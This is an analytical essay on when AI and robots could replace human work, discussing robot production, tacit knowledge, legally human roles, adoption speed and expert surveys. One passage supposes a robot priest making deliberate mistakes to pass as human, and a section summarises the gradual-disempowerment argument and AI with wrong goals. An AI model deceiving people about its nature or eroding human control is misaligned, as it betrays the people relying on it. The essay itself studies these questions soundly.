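Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, while Lee talks of 100 million to a billion robots. If the requirement is 10 million, output would have to double about every year to meet Cotra's ten-year forecast, at least if humanoids do most of the work. Counterpoint expects output to roughly triple in 2026, and IDC's forecast of 510,000 shipments in 2030 implies that they will nearly double every year from 2025. So output could grow that fast for a while, but doubling every year until 2036 would mean making about 51 million humanoids that year, more than half the number of motor vehicles the world now builds annually.

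The table also shows that production alone can't explain Lee's forecast. Even if output doubled only every two years, there would be 100 million robots by 2045, yet he gives self-sufficiency less than a 10% chance by about then. He must expect useful robots to arrive late. He allows another 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype with all the characteristics of a human body to enough cheap, repairable robots. Today's sales may therefore be a poor starting point, since making more robots that dance in theme parks doesn't make them able to work on a production line.

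Short lifespans matter less than slow growth in these figures, but only because two years is still fairly long. If 100 million robots each needed a factory repair every week, that would be 5.2 billion repairs a year.

### What chip workers know

Lee's next doubt is about tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers have and nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and the textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault.

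Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge while the workers are still there, because automating their jobs is profitable. She adds that AI may learn well enough that it could read the textbooks, run the factory badly at first and improve by trial and error.

They also disagree about how profitable automation would be. Collier points out that a shortage of trained people makes it hard to build chip factories in the United States, and Cotra expects demand for AI chips to exceed what TSMC, the main manufacturer, can make. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable. But he suspects machines already do most of the routine work, and people are there mainly to fix problems. If so, the jobs left to automate are the ones that depend most on tacit knowledge. Lee admits he doesn't know the industry well enough to hold a strong view.

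Cotra's first reply seems right about the most valuable factories. Lee's thought experiment removes the experts before anyone has learned from them, whereas Cotra's forecast assumes that AI and people will work side by side for years. Her second reply is weaker, because a wafer can take months to pass through a chip factory, so learning by trial and error would be slow even for a brilliant AI.

The problem may be worse among the suppliers. A chip factory relies on thousands of components and materials, and as Collier noted, there may be little incentive to train an AI to make each one. A small firm that makes a special valve could depend on two people who have never explained how they make it. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to cover such jobs, just as one language model learned to write essays, write programs and answer history questions at about the same time. Her forecast therefore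 depends a good deal on robots becoming able to do jobs they weren't trained for, which is where they now perform worst.

### The last 1%

Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of the work in many jobs and hire a person for the rest. A simple robot bolted to the floor is often cheaper and more durable than a humanoid, but someone has to bring it the parts. Toyota's plans fit this pattern. It estimates that it could need about 400,000 robots from 2028. La Opinión's *Toyota planea sumar 400,000 robots a sus fábricas desde 2028* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that most would be industrial equipment, although Vedomosti describes them all as humanoids. La Opinión adds that buyers worldwide took only about 7,000 humanoids for industrial and professional service work in 2025.

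The remaining human work is also scattered. People climb telephone poles to replace cables and crawl under buildings to connect them. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, that person has to be in Chile. Suppose 100,000 sites employ 50 people each, and robots take over 99% of the work. The remaining 1% would occupy 50,000 people full time. But if each site needs somebody present day and night, it needs about five people to cover the shifts, or 500,000 people across all the sites.

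Cotra suggested that an AI population might get by with millions of robots and only thousands of people, who could be unskilled workers wearing cameras and earpieces and following the AI's instructions. Lee thinks something like this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, but would take many more people, probably tens of millions. Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people, and Lee didn't object.

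These numbers are guesses. Cotra would like someone to map the whole chain of AI production, from mines and power plants to TSMC's factories, and record which tasks people do and which machines do at each step. Without such a map it is hard to tell how automated these industries are as a whole, since a mine with driverless trucks may still rely on mechanics to change the tyres.

They would also watch for different signs. Lee sees the spread of humanoid robots as the best early warning, because only a machine that can replace a person anywhere could remove the last 1%. Cotra would count any automation that reduces the number of people needed. Her measure seems more useful for a country that wants to keep its electricity on, because it would include a specialised robot that replaced half the power-line crews.

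### An industrial explosion

Some researchers think machines would take on the physical work soon after AI could do the thinking. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that industry could start expanding rapidly once AI can direct human workers, before robots replace them. Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, has estimated how fast a fully automated economy could grow.

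He uses the American government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what 402 industries buy from one another, together with data on the equipment and buildings each industry uses. He then calculates how fast the whole system could copy itself if it reinvested its output and also manufactured its own workers. He finds that physical output could double about every year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction time. If people consumed half the output, it would double every 20 months. At present people consume about four-fifths of what the economy makes, and extra factories are of little use without workers to staff them.

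The calculation assumes no new technology, and its result barely changes if robots and chips are ten times more expensive, so Brooks's doubts about falling prices do little to weaken it. Getting started would take longer, because few automated factories exist. Binder expects that if AGI arrived today, electricity generation would double in about four years and robot production would reach tens of millions within a few years. Growing from 50,000 robots a year to even 10 million in four years would require output to double about every six months.

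The main objection is to Binder's starting point. He defines AGI as AI that can do the work humans can do at a competitive cost, and argues that anything able to do every remote job could also control a robot. He says hardware is "not the bottleneck". But if Brooks is right about hands, or Lee about durability, an AI could be able to do every remote job years before it had suitable bodies. Binder also acknowledges that current systems are not close to AGI, so we can't infer from his growth rates when the expansion would start.

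Another objection is that some tasks may still need people. Binder replies that if people had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 could move to that one. As with other bottlenecks, this depends on how quickly people can change jobs, although a competent AI instructing them through an earpiece would help. The tables also measure what firms buy and own but not what their staff know, so they can't show how long staff at a new factory would take to learn to make good chips.

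Binder also thinks regulation would slow the expansion but not stop it, because a country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than its neighbours. Raw materials don't seem to be an obstacle either. Mining makes up only about 1% of output in his model, so much more expensive ores would hardly matter, though cheap oil would run out.

If Binder's premise holds, his model supports Cotra's view over Lee's on how long it would take to build the robots. It provides little evidence about whether robots will be skilled and durable enough by the 2030s.

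### Living machines

Cotra also considers a route that would bypass humanoids. Superintelligent AI might direct people and robots in laboratory research that led to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out. Living tissue can do things that steel and plastic can't, such as healing a cut finger, and he thinks sufficiently capable AI would probably find some way to do it. But he thinks it could take decades, and he compares the task to building a real bird, which engineers still can't do even though they make excellent aeroplanes.

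A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* proposed growing robots from something like fruit flies, which can double their total mass every one to three days. This is speculation, and nobody has built anything close to it. Cotra still finds it hard to give the biological route a very low probability, so her forecast could be right even if humanoid robots make little progress.

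## Are some roles load-bearing because a human holds them?

A machine that could do every task in a hospital or a courtroom still might not be able to replace the people there. The law may require a person who can be held responsible for a decision, patients may want a person to look after them, and a verdict may have authority only because citizens gave it. People can also refuse orders, which limits what anyone in power can do. Better AI won't remove these obstacles by itself, but people could remove most of them by changing rules or attitudes.

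### Someone to answer for the decision

On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which bars employers from relying only on AI to fire or discipline a worker, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains that, from July 2027, employers who rely "primarily" on an automated system for these decisions must have a person corroborate its output, using the data behind it or other evidence such as witness interviews. Employers can't use output that the reviewer is unable to corroborate. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that flags an employee as chronically absent when her file shows she is on protected leave.

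AI could learn to check the file for protected leave, and might do it more carefully than a busy manager. The law would still require the manager, however skilled the AI was. Politicians can also change which decisions the law covers. Elletson (2025), in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, reported that in October 2025 Newsom vetoed an earlier version as "overly broad". That bill would also have covered hiring and promotion, which the new law leaves out.

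Society needs medicine more urgently than it needs to fire workers, and another new California law bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, PYMNTS reports. Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* reports that lawyers may not fully hand over core work, such as drafting briefs, to AI. If every doctor in California vanished, a hospital that obeyed the law would have to stop making medical decisions, however good its AI was, though the legislature would probably suspend the rule within days.

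Not all the good reasons to want a responsible person require that person to do the job. A company can pay damages when its AI harms a patient, just as the operator of a driverless taxi can when there is no driver to sue. But a company can't go to prison, and a doctor may be more careful for fear of losing a licence that took ten years to earn. One senior doctor could perhaps answer for a thousand AI systems, but she couldn't check all their decisions, and it would be hard to justify punishing her for one she never saw.

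A legal need for people doesn't guarantee them good pay or bargaining power either. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, imagine an economy where somebody has to press the machines' on-switch every morning. Production stops without that person, but one is enough, and almost anyone could do it. Let *F*(*ℓ*, *m*) be the output of *ℓ* workers and *m* machines, and let *c*₀ be what it costs to keep one worker alive. Korinek and Juelfs call labour weakly redundant when

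∂*F*/∂*ℓ* < *c*₀

This means an additional worker adds less than it costs to keep a worker alive, and in a competitive market wages fall to what an additional worker adds. The only 300 specialists who could service the chip-printing machines would be in a far stronger position, because nobody could quickly replace them. People whose only job was to sign for an AI's decisions would be in a position closer to the switch-presser's, unless the law limited who could sign.

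### Wanting a person

Korinek and Juelfs use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that people would give to a human merely for being human, even if a machine could do it better and more cheaply. They suggest priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. They argue that such jobs will survive only if three things hold:

- **People can tell the difference.** A robot priest might understand its parishioners better than a human priest does, and make a few deliberate mistakes so that nobody noticed.
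- **They still prefer a human after seeing the results.** Insisting on human drivers would look worse if driverless cars killed far fewer people.
- **They can afford it.** If most income went to a few owners of machines, everyone else might want a human nurse and be unable to pay one.

Even then, there may be too few of these jobs to hold up wages in general.

The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* provides some evidence on the second condition. It describes a survey in which Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations. Participants rated each job twice, first with today's AI and then with an imagined AI that did the job better than people and for less money. They supported automating 30% of the occupations with today's AI and 58% with the imagined one. But they still rejected AI as clergy, childcare workers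 and therapists, because they thought using it in those jobs was wrong however well it performed.

Friis and Riley conclude that only a small set of jobs is off limits in principle and that most resistance will fade as AI improves. The survey supports the first claim better than the second. Participants did not support using even the better and cheaper AI in 42% of occupations, and none of them had encountered such an AI. The results for individual occupations are also rough, because each has few ratings. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) cites the study's total of 23,570 ratings, or about 25 per occupation.

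Childcare matters most here, because many parents couldn't go to work without it. But survey answers reflect what people would choose while human carers are available. Without those carers, parents would have to choose between a robot and staying at home, and some who had called robot childcare wrong would probably use it. Whatever parents prefer, young children may need human company to develop well, in which case machines would do only part of the job. Nobody could be sure until some children raised with robot carers had grown up.

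### Consent

A court ruling works only if most people who lose in court accept it. Beliefs can create facts in this way. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) borrows the example of a bank run from sociology. If enough customers believe a sound bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does. An AI judge could be more accurate than any human and still have no authority because people ignored it. If people came to trust it, its rulings would bind them.

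Korinek and Juelfs think that well-calibrated AI judges might be more humane and more accurate than human ones, because they could avoid the bias and random variation in human sentencing. But *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 85% of Americans said AIs should remain subservient to humans. People might still accept an AI judge for parking fines if they could appeal to a human, much as they accept a junior official whose decisions a court can overturn.

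Voters differ from judges because they delegate authority rather than receive it. The public could in principle delegate a judge's authority to a machine by amending a constitution, but a country that let machines vote in place of its citizens would no longer be a democracy. The voter's role doesn't depend on a skill that AI could match. An AI that predicted every ballot correctly would save the cost of an election, but citizens would not have agreed to the result.

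Jurors work out what happened, which AI might come to do better, but they also represent the community. If a jury thinks a law is unjust, it can acquit a defendant it believes is guilty, which an AI that only established the facts would not do.

### The power to refuse

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners seized power in Moscow and planned to storm the Russian parliament. They had enough weapons, but officers of the KGB's special forces refused to attack, and the coup collapsed within three days.

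Soldiers who might disobey are one of the few things that can stop a coup once it has started, but they are a defect by any ordinary measure of military output. An army of machines that always obeyed would score higher on Cotra's removal test, and might even reach supremacy, because removing the people would make it more effective. It would also remove this protection against coups.

Developers could train AI soldiers and officials to refuse illegal orders. But whoever controlled the training could remove this behavior from every copy at once, whereas the plotters in Moscow had to win over their officers group by group. A law could instead require humans at certain points in the chain of command. Unlike the rule about firing workers, such a law would mainly restrain the people best placed to repeal it.

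### When institutions stop needing people

In a position paper on gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) extend this worry from armies to whole societies. They argue that institutions serve people partly because the institutions need them, and that competition would erode this need. As AI takes over the work of employees, officials and soldiers, companies and governments that rely on it would outcompete those that don't, so even leaders who would rather keep people involved would feel pressure to replace them. A state that lived mainly on taxes from AI profits would have little reason to give its citizens a say. AI could also give the state unprecedented influence over what citizens think and do, making it harder for them to organise in response.

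The same could happen to culture. Societies have so far tended to drop customs that leave their members unable to work, because they have needed the labour. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an otherwise critical response, accepts that this constraint would disappear once nobody needed human labour.

None of this requires an AI that wants power. The economy could grow the whole time, so output statistics would give no warning. They don't measure whether the output goes to people, which would have depended on human participation.

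The response in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes four main objections:

- **People would still own things.** If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, governments can tax them.
- **Some people would stay in charge.** A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. With honest AI advisers they would see their own disempowerment coming and could agree to prevent it. The post guesses that power concentrated in a few hands, or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals, is each about ten times likelier than every human losing power to AI that does what its developers intend.
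- **Handing over decisions could be good.** People are often selfish and incompetent, and an AI that really had their interests at heart might govern better.
- **There would be time to react.** A slow problem becomes easier to understand as it unfolds, and people could use AI to help solve it.

The first objection is weaker than it looks, because property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Someone who loses her savings today can go back to work. If nobody needed her work, she would depend entirely on the government, which would have little reason to protect her once it no longer relied on her. The fourth objection has a similar weakness, because people would need strikes and votes to react, and they would be losing both.

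The second objection is the most convincing, though anyone outside those few dozen can take little comfort from it. Holding office doesn't always mean keeping power. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, though he has no say over them. But English kings knew they were losing that power, because it took a civil war and a revolution to remove it.

Jedlička thinks scenarios like this one leave out conflict. In his reading, every feedback loop in the paper makes things worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He expects people to organise against AI well before it makes them unnecessary, and suggests that the biggest upheavals may come from the expectation of advanced AI. California's new laws look like a mild case of this resistance. But legislators passed them while employers still needed workers, so the laws don't show that people could win similar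 ones later.

On balance, the argument makes a good case that most people could lose their leverage, and a much weaker one that everybody would.

### Should a forecast count these roles?

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that by 2060 machines will be able to do all the work society depends on, ignoring any advantage of simply being human. She also gives a 50% chance that, if they can, the law will let them do it without a person signing off. Her forecast that both will happen is therefore 30%. Adding voting to the list of capabilities would reduce that forecast to zero, however good AI becomes.

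We learn little about technology from the second and third versions. It therefore seems better to leave out the advantage of being human, as Grace and colleagues do, and to ask separately whether people will let machines take the roles they now reserve for humans. Combining the two questions hides the reason for a late date. One forecaster might say 2100 because she expects robots to stay clumsy, and another because she expects voters to protect human doctors.

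It is sometimes hard to tell whether a person does a job well because of skill or because they are human. A patient may recover faster because she believes that another person cares about her. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing results when patients know whether a human or an AI is treating them with results when they don't. If an AI therapist working by text matched human therapists only when patients couldn't tell the difference, it would have the skill but would still do the job worse in any country that required it to identify itself as an AI.

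Whether to count these roles also depends on why someone is asking. They don't matter for self-sufficient AI, because if every human were dead, there would be nobody to govern, comfort or persuade. For someone worried about a coup, refusal matters most. That person would want to forecast when a government could run its army and police without human cooperation, which could happen while the power grid still depended on human repair workers.

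## How long would replacement take once AI was able to do the work?

If a robot could do everything a power-line worker does, at a price the power company could afford, the company would still have to order thousands of robots, connect them to its control room, satisfy its regulator and insurer, and decide what to do about its crews. Estimates of the delay between AI being able to do the work and actually doing it range from a couple of years to several decades. Two people who both expect AI to be able to do the work in 2035 might therefore disagree about whether it will replace workers in 2037 or 2060.

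### Why it might take decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case that replacement would take a long time in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. By "normal" they mean that AI will change the economy the way electricity did, in four stages, though they put it on the scale of the industrial revolution. Narayanan illustrated the stages with software in a 2026 conference talk. Researchers improve the models (methods), and companies turn the models into things people can use, such as coding agents (products). People then try the products and learn what works (early adoption). Finally, firms and whole industries reorganise around the technology (adaptation). In software, firms might have their own staff build a program for each team instead of buying programs that millions of others use.

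Narayanan thinks adaptation takes decades and has barely begun, even in software. His main precedent is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which drove all the machines through gears and belts. Owners who swapped the steam engine for electric power and changed nothing else gained little. The large gains came after they realised they could send electricity wherever they needed it, and so lay out the factory as an assembly line. This took about 40 years and also required new labour laws and new ways of training and hiring workers.

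The comparison with electrification fits AI that does part of a job better than it fits AI that could do all of it. Electric power replaced the steam engine but did none of the engineers' work, so people had to work out the new factory layout themselves. AI that could do everything people do could help reorganize the work, and could fill the existing jobs in the meantime.

Narayanan also lists obstacles that a better model won't remove. Someone has to connect AI to a firm's existing systems, give it access to the workers' tacit knowledge, and change rules that forbid useful applications. He thinks removing these obstacles matters so much that today's models could transform the economy over a couple of decades even if they never improved.

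*Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) looks at the profession that has adopted AI fastest. It divides a software engineer's work into deciding what to build, designing and coding it, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and taking responsibility for the result. AI has mostly shortened the design and coding. In a study the paper cites of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases.

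This gap is less surprising if execution is only part of the work. Narayanan puts it at perhaps a third. If AI made execution eight times as fast and changed nothing else, the whole job would take 2/3 + 1/24, or about 71%, of the time it used to, and output would rise by 41%. Even instant execution would raise output by only 50%. Counting lines of code also exaggerates the speed-up, because engineers throw much of the code away. In another study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, only 44% of the code that agents produced remained in the versions developers saved.

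The GitHub study is good evidence that faster coding alone doesn't replace engineers. It can't show what firms would do with AI that could also decide what to build and check that it worked. Narayanan and Kapoor think even AI like that would change little. They argue that once AI can make a decision well, every competitor can use it to make that decision, so people move on to harder ones. They also argue that a team can't answer for software it doesn't understand. But the argument about competition assumes that people will always be better at some harder decisions, which would stop being true if AI could do all the work. Someone would still have to answer for the software, but it would have to be a human only for as long as law or custom required it.

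### Why it might take only a few years

Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay widespread adoption inside the AI industry by more than a couple of years, though she calls the question an open research problem. In a footnote on Planned Obsolescence, she argues that AI is not a heavily regulated consumer industry and that its managers like new technology. AI companies already automate as much of their research as they can, and she guesses that chip designers do the same. If a supplier is slow to automate, an AI company could take over that part of the business itself. She also expects the industry to be using older AI systems widely by the time AI can do everything, so companies would only have to fit the newest models into work AI already does.

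There is some evidence that customers who already use AI take up better models within months. According to OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, weekly requests per active business user to its large reasoning models grew 3.5 times between April and November 2026, while total requests per user grew only 1.4 times. OpenAI released three new families of models in that period. However, OpenAI has an interest in reporting strong demand, and sending a model a harder question is a much smaller step than handing over a job.

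Cotra's estimate is more convincing for AI research and chip design than for the rest of what she counts as the AI industry, such as mines and power plants. An AI company that bought a power station would still have to follow safety rules and wait for electrical transformers. Her estimate also doesn't cover hospitals, courts or farms.

In *My AI Opinions*, posted on his blog Astral Codex Ten in June 2026, Scott Alexander defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. He gives no 75% point because he expects other changes to have made the idea obsolete by then.

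Alexander bases his ten-year estimate on the spread of the personal computer. He reckons that it took about 20 years from when computers became invaluable for most jobs to when most jobs used them. He halves that figure because AI companies' revenue has grown faster than computer makers' did at the same stage. Almost all the probability he gives to more than ten years comes from the chance that regulation slows replacement. But he notes that regulation delayed even Waymo's driverless taxis by only about five years, and he expects AI's success in unregulated jobs to persuade regulators to allow it in regulated ones.

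The personal computer may be a poor guide, because workers kept their jobs and used the computer to do them. Replacing the workers would be a bigger change for a firm, though it would also save far more money. Alexander's gap also ends when AI does half of office work, and much of what society depends on would remain. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, such as

*a*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *m*)))

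where *a* is the share of the work that AI does in year *t*, *m* is the year when it reaches half, and *r* sets the speed. If AI took ten years to go from 1% to 50% on this curve, it would need about five more to reach 90% and ten more to reach 99%.

### How far AI has spread

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks, and its results are the best guide to AI use at ordinary American firms. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows that the share of firms using AI in any business function rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that the share has reached about 41% among firms with at least 250 employees. Before November 2025, the bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, so older figures look much lower.

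IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the next reading slipped to 24.2%, but the share of firms answering "do not know" jumped from 9.6% to 13.9%. The bureau had just begun calling AI "Super Intelligence" in its questions, as an executive order required. The new name makes the reading hard to interpret, though nobody has shown that it caused the change.

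If use kept growing along an S-shaped curve at the previous year's rate, half of American firms would use AI by about the end of 2028 and 90% by 2033. Replacement could take longer, because a firm counts as a user even if only one employee drafts advertisements with a chatbot.

Other surveys produce much higher figures because they reach different firms and count different things. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses pay for an AI product. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69% of their firms used AI. Most of the executives used it themselves, but for an average of only an hour and a half a week.

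Heavy use is much rarer. Nairametrics' *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge* (2026) reports that in most of the countries studied by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, between 60% and 75% of adults use generative AI at least occasionally, but fewer than 10% use it for work every day. In a survey of small firms that had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme, 86% used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to the Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Early adoption is therefore well under way but adaptation is rare, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

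### What firms have gained

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey that the consulting firm McKinsey ran in May and June. Among respondents from organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, 40% said they were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Four in five respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, but 37% thought it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as the year before.

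This pattern also fits the slow view, since an employee who finishes a report an hour early adds nothing to profits unless the firm finds a use for the hour. Nearly three quarters of the few organisations that gained most from AI had fundamentally redesigned how they worked, compared with a quarter of the others. The survey can't show that redesign caused the gains, because a well-run firm may be better at both redesigning work and benefiting from AI. It also relies on what respondents believe about their own organisations.

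One result suggests adaptation may have started sooner than Narayanan thinks. Nearly a third of respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy a piece of software because it could build its own with AI. This is an early form of the change he imagines for the software industry.

According to Nairametrics, the OECD estimates that existing use of AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Most of this gain has not yet been realised, and the OECD expects it to take time while firms reorganise.

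Firms have also predicted poorly how soon AI would replace their staff. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. A year later, 14% said that it had, and 39% now expect it to. Firms seem to predict their use of AI much better. At the beginning of 2025, about 9% of American firms planned to be using AI within six months, and by the end of June about 9% were, according to the Federal Reserve (2026).

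### Jobs

AI has directly replaced few people so far. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 66% of firms that use AI said it only helps people with their tasks, and 2% of firms had cut jobs because of it. Job cuts were more common at firms that used AI in many parts of the business and spent more on changing their operations. So replacement may speed up as firms move from trying AI to reorganising around it.

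In March 2025 New York State began asking companies that announce mass layoffs whether AI was a reason. Narayanan and Kapoor found that only one company had said yes by late May 2026, in a case that affected 46 of about 25,000 workers. In a survey, 59% of American hiring managers said they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounds better than a shortage of money. On an official form, companies may instead have an incentive to play down AI's role, so neither figure can be taken at face value.

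Layoff counts may also understate AI's effect on employment. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that firms tend to adjust by hiring less, which avoids severance pay and keeps the people whose tacit knowledge makes AI useful. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports that small firms were about four times as likely to have skipped a hire because of AI as to have laid someone off. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite Federal Reserve economists, who estimate that the number of software engineers is growing about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would without AI. Slower hiring mostly hurts people looking for a first job, so young workers could do badly for years before total employment falls.

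Staff turnover gives a rough speed for replacement without layoffs. If 10% of a firm's staff leave each year and it hires nobody, half of the original staff will remain after about six and a half years, and a tenth after 22. If 20% leave each year, it takes about three years to get down to half and ten to get down to a tenth. A firm under pressure from competitors could go faster by dismissing people, but without layoffs there could be a long gap between AI being able to do the work and AI replacing the staff, even if managers trusted it completely.

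Translators and radiologists are the best-known examples of people keeping their jobs after AI became good at their central task. Narayanan says AI was almost as good as human translators nearly a decade ago, yet the number of translators has stayed about the same. Around the same time, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, now uses more than 250 AI models and has 55% more radiologists than it had then, according to Prospect. When work gets cheaper, customers want more of it, and this extra demand creates work for people if part of the job still requires a person.

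These cases show that people don't always lose their jobs as soon as AI nearly matches them. They are weaker evidence about what happens when AI fully matches people, since extra demand for translation would then go to the cheaper machine. Employment figures also don't measure how much society needs the workers. A translator who spends the day correcting machine drafts still counts as a translator, even if nearly all the output would be produced without her. The number of jobs could therefore stay flat while a profession passed Cotra's thresholds for adequacy and parity.

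### Could AI speed up its own spread?

People have done nearly all the work of introducing AI so far, and they often lack the skills. In a British government survey, described in ABC Money's *BCC says wider AI adoption could lift UK GDP more than 10%* (2026), 67% of the firms already using AI and 78% of those that intended to start reported that a shortage of skills or knowledge was a problem. AI that could do most office jobs would have those skills. Alexander imagines a company signing a contract one day and the AI starting to connect itself to the company's systems the next. The AI could handle security, write any missing software and teach the staff to work with it.

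Alexander also expects AI to keep improving while it spreads. His median estimate is that AI will be clearly smarter than the top human experts in 90% of fields four years after it can do 90% of office jobs. His median for AI actually doing half of those jobs is ten years, so a much better AI might handle the later part of its own introduction. Past technologies such as the electric motor could not do this, so their history probably overstates how long replacement would take, at least for office work.

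Some steps would take time however clever the AI was. Narayanan gives the example of medical trials, which often need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years. Trials delay human researchers just as much, so they would slow down new cures without keeping people in the researchers' jobs. But they would delay replacement when the AI itself was being tested. For example, a hospital would have to wait five years to learn how many of a robot surgeon's patients survive that long.

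Trust has a similar limit, because people often gain it by watching a machine handle problems. A firm can learn within weeks whether AI processes its invoices properly, and mistakes are easy to fix. A power company might have to wait years to see how robots cope with a severe ice storm, unless it was willing to rely on simulations. Narayanan and Kapoor note that automation eliminated only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 American census. That was the lift operator, and push-button lifts had been around for decades by the time the job disappeared.

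Construction would probably be the slowest part of replacing the work that society depends on. AI can plan a factory faster than people can, but people or robots still have to build it, and the supply of capable robots would start small even if output doubled every year. AI would also need chips and electricity to do office work. In McKinsey's survey, one in five respondents said their organisation already limits its use of AI because of the running costs.

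How much each of these delays matters depends on whether people are still there to do the work. A utility can spend ten years testing robots while human crews keep the power on. If the crews vanished, it would abandon most of the tests and rules within days, but it would have only the robots that already existed.

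## What dates do surveys and forecasting platforms give?

AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about every occupation instead of every task, they gave 2098. The survey was the fourth by the research project AI Impacts, which published the results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business news site Portfolio reports both dates.

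Other groups have forecast different events. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel about AGI in April and May 2026. Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has two long-running questions on AGI, each with well over a thousand forecasters. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

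| Who answered, and when | Event | Median date | Physical work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | High-level machine intelligence (HLMI): unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2042 | Yes |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Full automation of labour: machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 2098 | Yes |
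| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI on sale can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 | No |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI": one system passes a conversation test, two written tests and a video game | August 2028 | No |
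| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system": one system passes a harder conversation test and two written tests, and assembles a model car | October 2032 | One task |
| Cybernews poll, October 2026 | AI can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person | Two thirds say by 2031 | No |

Only the AI Impacts questions cover everything society depends on, and unfortunately their two answers are also the furthest apart.

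### How the researchers' dates have moved

AI Impacts has asked nearly the same questions four times.

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Some accounts give 2059 for the 2022 survey, because *2022 AI expert survey results* first reported the answer as 37 years.

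The survey forecast for HLMI fell from 45 years away in 2016 to 18 years away at the end of 2024. Most of the change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. AI Impacts also expanded its invitations from two publication venues to six in 2023, but this doesn't explain the earlier date, because Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the original two venues had very similar opinions to the whole sample.

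Three revisions in the same direction are a mild reason to expect another. If forecasters had already allowed for everything they could foresee, their next revision would be as likely to move the date later as earlier. But the date for full automation moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 66 years earlier, so it doesn't show a steady trend.

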